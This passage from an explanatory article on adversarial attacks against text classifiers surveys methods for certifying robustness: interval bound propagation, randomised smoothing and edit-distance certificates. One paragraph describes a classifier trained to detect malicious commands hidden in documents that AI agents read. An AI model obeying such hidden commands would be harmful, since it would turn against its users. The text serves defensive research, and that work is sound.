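The researchers also had to limit the edits to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs. When the inner attack could turn a word into another English word, the model's accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 74.7% to 65.5%. Barring such edits, as in the original HotFlip attack experiments, avoided most of the loss.

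Fast attacks can still make a model look more robust than it is. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) compared A2T, a fast word-substitution attack guided by gradients, with a new genetic search. On film reviews, A2T reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 59.8%, while the genetic search reduced it to 19.5%. The genetic search queried the model six to eight times as often. It took almost four times as long as A2T on BERT but was faster on the two smaller networks.

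Better searching accounts for only part of that difference. The genetic search changed 21% of the words in the BERT test, compared with 12% for A2T, and placed fewer limits on replacements. Some of its edits, such as "per screen" for "the screen", are ungrammatical, and others may change the meaning, so not all of the altered texts are clearly adversarial examples. Singh and colleagues also attacked only models without adversarial training, so their results don't show how much of the robustness gained from that training would remain under the genetic search.

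The computation needed for the inner attack still constrains security work. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a classifier to spot commands that attackers hide in documents read by AI agents. In one version of the training, they had a language model paraphrase the malicious commands without optimising the wording against the classifier. They acknowledged that this was far weaker than the attacks used in security testing, but it took much less computation. The paraphrases tended to work somewhat better than embedding noise, much as real flips had in the HotFlip experiment.

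## Certified robustness: proving that no allowed edit changes the answer

When a perturbation set is too large to test exhaustively, researchers can try to compute a certificate, a mathematical proof that the model gives the same answer for every altered text in the set. The proof also covers edits that no attack has found.

### What a certificate covers

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which the model is right and such a proof succeeds. A proof can fail even when no damaging edit exists, so certified accuracy may be too low but never too high. An attack errs in the other direction, which gives

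$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{adversarial accuracy}$$

If the two outer figures are close, they pin down robust accuracy without an exhaustive test.

A certificate covers only the edits in the perturbation set, so a proof against neighbouring-key typos doesn't cover a deleted letter. It also doesn't show that the allowed edits preserve the meaning, which depends on how well the researchers chose them. One synonym list, for example, allowed "fails loudly" to become "fails aloud". And when nobody knows the correct category of a new text, a certificate shows only that the allowed edits won't change the model's answer, which may still be wrong.

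### Passing limits through a network

In 2019, Jia and colleagues at Stanford and Huang and colleagues at DeepMind applied robustness certificates to neural text classifiers. Both groups adapted interval bound propagation (IBP), a method from image classification that passes lower and upper bounds through the network instead of single values.

The Stanford group let an attacker replace any number of words in a text, each with one of up to eight similar words. IBP begins by drawing a box around each word and its substitutes, recording the lowest and highest value among them for each number in the embedding. The box contains every allowed word, along with many points that don't correspond to any word. Because each position in the text has its own box, IBP doesn't have to list the $10^{31}$ versions of a typical review.

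Each layer then turns limits on its inputs into limits on its outputs. For a linear layer that computes $ax+b$ from an input between $\ell$ and $u$, the output lies between $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$, where

$$\mu = a\,\frac{\ell+u}{2}+b, \qquad r = |a|\,\frac{u-\ell}{2}$$

With several inputs, IBP adds their contributions. It applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to both limits. Finally, it checks whether the correct class still scores highest in the worst case.

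Suppose a word's embedding is the single number 0.5, and its two substitutes have embeddings of 0.2 and 0.9. The network below is an invented example. Its last step computes the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the rival class's score.

| Step | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the three words | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Linear layer, $z = 2x - 1$ | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| ReLU, $h = \max(0, z)$ | 0 | 0.8 |
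| Margin, $1 - h$ | 0.2 | 1 |

The last step subtracts $h$, so the margin is lowest when $h$ is highest. Even then the margin is above zero, so neither substitute can change the answer.

The limits are exact in this example, but IBP often gives limits that are too wide. If a network computes $h$ twice and subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but IBP treats the copies as independent and gives limits of −0.8 and 0.8. The extra width can build up from layer to layer.

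Jia and colleagues added rules for two operations common in language models. For multiplication, the product of two numbers lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of their limits. For a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add to 1, a word's share is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. These rules extended IBP to LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, and to attention, which Ebrahimi had listed a year earlier as something existing proofs could not handle.

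### Training on the worst-case bound

IBP can prove almost nothing about an ordinarily trained network, because its limits are too wide. Both groups therefore made the limits part of the training. In the Stanford version, the model minimises

$$(1-\kappa)\,J(x,y) + \kappa\,\overline{J}(x,y)$$

where $J$ is the ordinary loss, $\overline{J}$ is IBP's upper limit on the loss over all allowed versions of the text, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between them. HotFlip training uses the loss on an edit that a search has found, which may be lower than the worst case. The IBP limit can never be lower than the worst case, so reducing it holds down the loss on every allowed version at once.

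Jia and colleagues started with small boxes and enlarged them during training. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. They also trained an extra layer to rearrange the word embeddings so that similar words fitted into tighter boxes. Without this layer, they could not certify more than 52.2% of the reviews they used for tuning.

These are their results for a convolutional network on 1,000 film reviews from IMDB:

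| Training method | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random word substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IBP training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Robust accuracy on these reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0% for the IBP-trained model, and between 0.3% and 35.2% for the model trained on random substitutions. The second model's low certified accuracy may therefore come as much from loose limits as from real weakness. IBP was also far faster than the genetic attack, certifying all 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds.

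IBP training took longer and lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The IBP-trained model classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggested that tighter limits or better optimisation might help.

They also considered a simpler defence, which would give similar words the same embedding so that swapping them had no effect. But each word's similar words have similar words of their own, so merging all the linked words would put 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into one group, including both "good" and "bad".

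### When only a few edits are allowed

Huang and colleagues limited the attacker to two or three edits per text, a limit that boxes represent poorly. Any character might be edited, so the box at each position must include that character's possible replacements. Together, the boxes then also include texts in which every character has changed.

The DeepMind team used a simplex instead, a shape whose corners are the original text and stretched versions of the texts with one edit. If $x_0$ is the original text's embedding, $p_m$ the embedding after the $m$-th possible single edit, and $\delta$ the number of edits allowed, the simplex contains all points

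$$x_0 + \delta \sum_m w_m (p_m - x_0), \qquad w_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m w_m \le 1$$

With $\delta = 3$, a text with three edits has a weight of 1/3 on each, and the weights add up to 1. Changing all 26 letters of the "million times" sentence would need 26 weights of 1/3, which add up to far more than the limit of 1. The simplex for that sentence has 27 corners, while an exhaustive test must run 2,951 versions. The researchers passed each corner through the first layer, took the lowest and highest result for each output, and continued with ordinary IBP.

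The table compares their IBP-trained models with the HotFlip-trained ones. The robust accuracies come from trying every allowed edit.

| Test | Clean accuracy, HotFlip → IBP | Robust accuracy, HotFlip → IBP |
|---|---|---|
| SST characters | 79.0% → 74.2% | 25.8% → 73.1% |
| SST words | 85.0% → 81.7% | 74.6% → 76.5% |
| AG News characters | 90.5% → 87.6% | 81.6% → 87.1% |

IBP training produced a more robust model than HotFlip training each time, but its advantage varied. On character-level SST, where HotFlip had missed most of the vulnerable texts, IBP training gained 47 points. On word-level SST, it gained only 1.9 points, less than the 3.3 points it lost on clean text. A developer who expected few attacks might reasonably prefer HotFlip training in the word-level case.

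The 74.2% certified in the Stanford experiment cannot be compared with these figures because the attacker there could change every word. Neither group's perturbation set covers the original HotFlip attack, which could replace a character with any other.

Huang and colleagues used shallow networks and warned that the limits would probably loosen with more layers. Both groups also certified only substitutions. Insertions and deletions change a text's length and shift everything after them, so they don't fit a method that assigns limits to fixed positions.

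### Combining HotFlip with bounds

Zhang and colleagues tried to get around this restriction in 2020 with A3T, the hybrid training method from the previous section. A3T first searches for damaging insertions, deletions or swaps. It then computes interval bounds around the texts it finds, to cover further changes such as neighbouring-key typos or synonyms.

With HotFlip as the search, A3T had higher robust accuracy than HotFlip training alone in eight of nine tests, by 0.4 to 11.3 points. In the ninth, which used deletions on character-level SST, its robust accuracy was 5.1 points lower. The bounds therefore usually helped, but they could not make up for every edit the search missed.

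For swaps and neighbouring-key typos, which keep the text's length, the researchers could also train with bounds alone. On AG News, this worked about as well as A3T, with a robust accuracy of 86.9%. But bounds that are too loose can make a model much less accurate. On character-level SST, training with bounds alone reduced clean accuracy from 77.0% to 58.8%, where chance is 50%, while A3T with HotFlip kept it at 73.6%.

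A3T does not itself produce certificates, because part of its training relies on a search. The robust accuracies above come from exhaustive tests.

### Certifying BERT by voting

Randomised smoothing uses a model to classify many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common answer. This avoids tracing limits through the network. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) used it to certify BERT against synonym substitutions. They made each copy by replacing every word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words, which could include the original word.

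The proof rests on the overlap between these sets. Suppose an attacker replaces one word with a synonym, and the two words' sets have 90 of their 100 members in common. The random copies then come from nearly the same pool as before, so no answer's share of the vote can change by more than 10 percentage points. In general, if the sets for the $j$-th replaced word overlap by at least a fraction $q_j$, the largest possible change is

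$$q_X = 1 - \prod_j q_j$$

The attacker might lower the winner's share by $q_X$ and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than $2q_X$. With an overlap of 0.9, one replacement requires a lead of more than 20 points. Ten replacements would require a lead of about 130 points, which is impossible. Ye and colleagues could still let the attacker change every word, because many sets can overlap completely. If a word's whole chain of synonyms has fewer than 100 members, they all share the same set, and swapping them doesn't affect the vote.

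The smoothed BERT had a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. Ordinary BERT classified 91% of clean reviews correctly but only 20.1% under a strong synonym attack. The certificate is statistical because the researchers estimated the vote shares from a sample of copies, so it holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%. It also applies only to the voting system, not to BERT on its own.

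The size of the sets involves a trade-off. With a smaller convolutional network, sets of up to 20 words gave 88.47% clean accuracy but only 65.58% certified accuracy. Sets of up to 100 words raised certified accuracy to 81.16% while barely lowering clean accuracy, but sets of up to 1,000 reduced both accuracies to below 68%.

Ye and colleagues also reran the two earlier IBP methods with their own synonym lists. The Stanford method certified 79.74% of IMDB reviews, compared with 74.2% in the original experiment. The lists may not account for the whole difference, but they show why a certified accuracy means little unless the allowed edits are specified. On Amazon reviews, the Stanford method certified only 14.00%, and *SAFER* certified 24.92%.

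### Insertions and deletions

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended smoothing to inserted, deleted and reordered words, using a different kind of random noise for each. They reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on LSTM and BERT models. But their guarantees for insertions and substitutions are stated as distances between embeddings, which are hard to translate into a number of edits.

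Edit distance is easier to interpret. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, introduced Lipslev, which certifies character edits by limiting how quickly a model's output can change. If one edit can reduce the margin by at most $G$, the answer survives at least

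$$\left\lfloor \frac{\text{margin}}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits, rounded down to a whole number. With a margin of 2.3 and $G = 1$, for instance, two edits still leave a margin of at least 0.3. Lipslev finds $G$ by multiplying together the largest change that each layer can cause, and training scales every layer to keep $G$ at 1 or below.

On AG News, the most accurate Lipslev model classified 74.80% of clean texts correctly. Its certified accuracy was 38.80% against one edit and 13.93% against two. Trying every possible single edit showed that its robust accuracy against one edit was 62.07%, so the proof failed for more than a third of the robust texts. But the proof took about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive test.

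These scores are far below the 87.1% that IBP training reached on the same dataset, but the task was much harder. Lipslev allowed any character in the dataset's alphabet at any position, which gave up to 85,686 versions of a text with one edit. The DeepMind set contained at most 722 versions. Even so, two edits are far fewer than the 20 that the original HotFlip attack could make in a 200-character text.

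Lipslev also greatly reduced clean accuracy. On SST, a network with just one convolutional layer reached 87.2% with ordinary training, but its certifiable version reached only 66.6%. Transformers, the attention-based networks behind BERT and most current language models, are harder to certify because there is no general limit on how quickly their output can change. Most of them also read tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so one typo can alter the input in several places.

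Voting gives stronger results for larger models. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) certified RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by deleting random tokens from each copy of the text before the vote. Deletion alone protects against all three kinds of edit. If the method deletes 90% of tokens, a one-token word that an attacker inserts disappears from 90% of the copies, which then look just like copies of the original text. A substituted token disappears equally often, so one such edit can change the vote by at most 10 percentage points.

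Earlier methods used the same deletion rate for every text. AdaptDel deletes more from longer texts because they can lose more words and still be recognisable. Across four tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, this raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50% over earlier smoothing methods, while accuracy on unedited texts fell by at most 2%. But the certificate counts edits to tokens, so a single typo may count as more than one edit. The certificate also holds only with high probability and requires 5,000 runs of the model per text, 1,000 to choose the answer and 4,000 to certify it.

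### How large a model can be certified

Methods that analyse a network's internal calculations still work mainly for small models. In *S-GBT* (June 2026), Bouri, Erradi and Saoud limit both how quickly a model's output changes and how quickly that rate itself changes. They report 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than a method that limits only the first. But they derive their method only for LSTMs and convolutional networks, and only for synonym substitutions. Similar proofs exist for transformers, though *Text-CRS* notes that they restrict the number and size of the layers.

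Voting has no such restriction, since it uses only the model's answers. Researchers have used it to certify BERT and RoBERTa, which have more than 100 million parameters, against synonym swaps from a fixed list or a limited number of token edits. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends it to models that take text and a second, continuous input, and covers changes to both at once. For much larger models, the main obstacle is the computation needed to run the model thousands of times per text.

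In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026), Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski reduced the computation required by accepting a weaker guarantee. They replaced the certificate with a quick check, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and used a sample of typical inputs to set how strict the check should be. In a test on images, the check needed one run of the model instead of 1,950, although choosing the answer by vote took another 50. It approved 56% of the images, compared with 70% for full smoothing.

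The quick check guarantees only that, on average, attackers will have changed the answer for at most a chosen share of the inputs that pass, set at 5% in this test. It doesn't prove anything about an individual input. The guarantee assumes that the original inputs resemble the sample, so it may not hold if an attacker can also choose which texts to alter.
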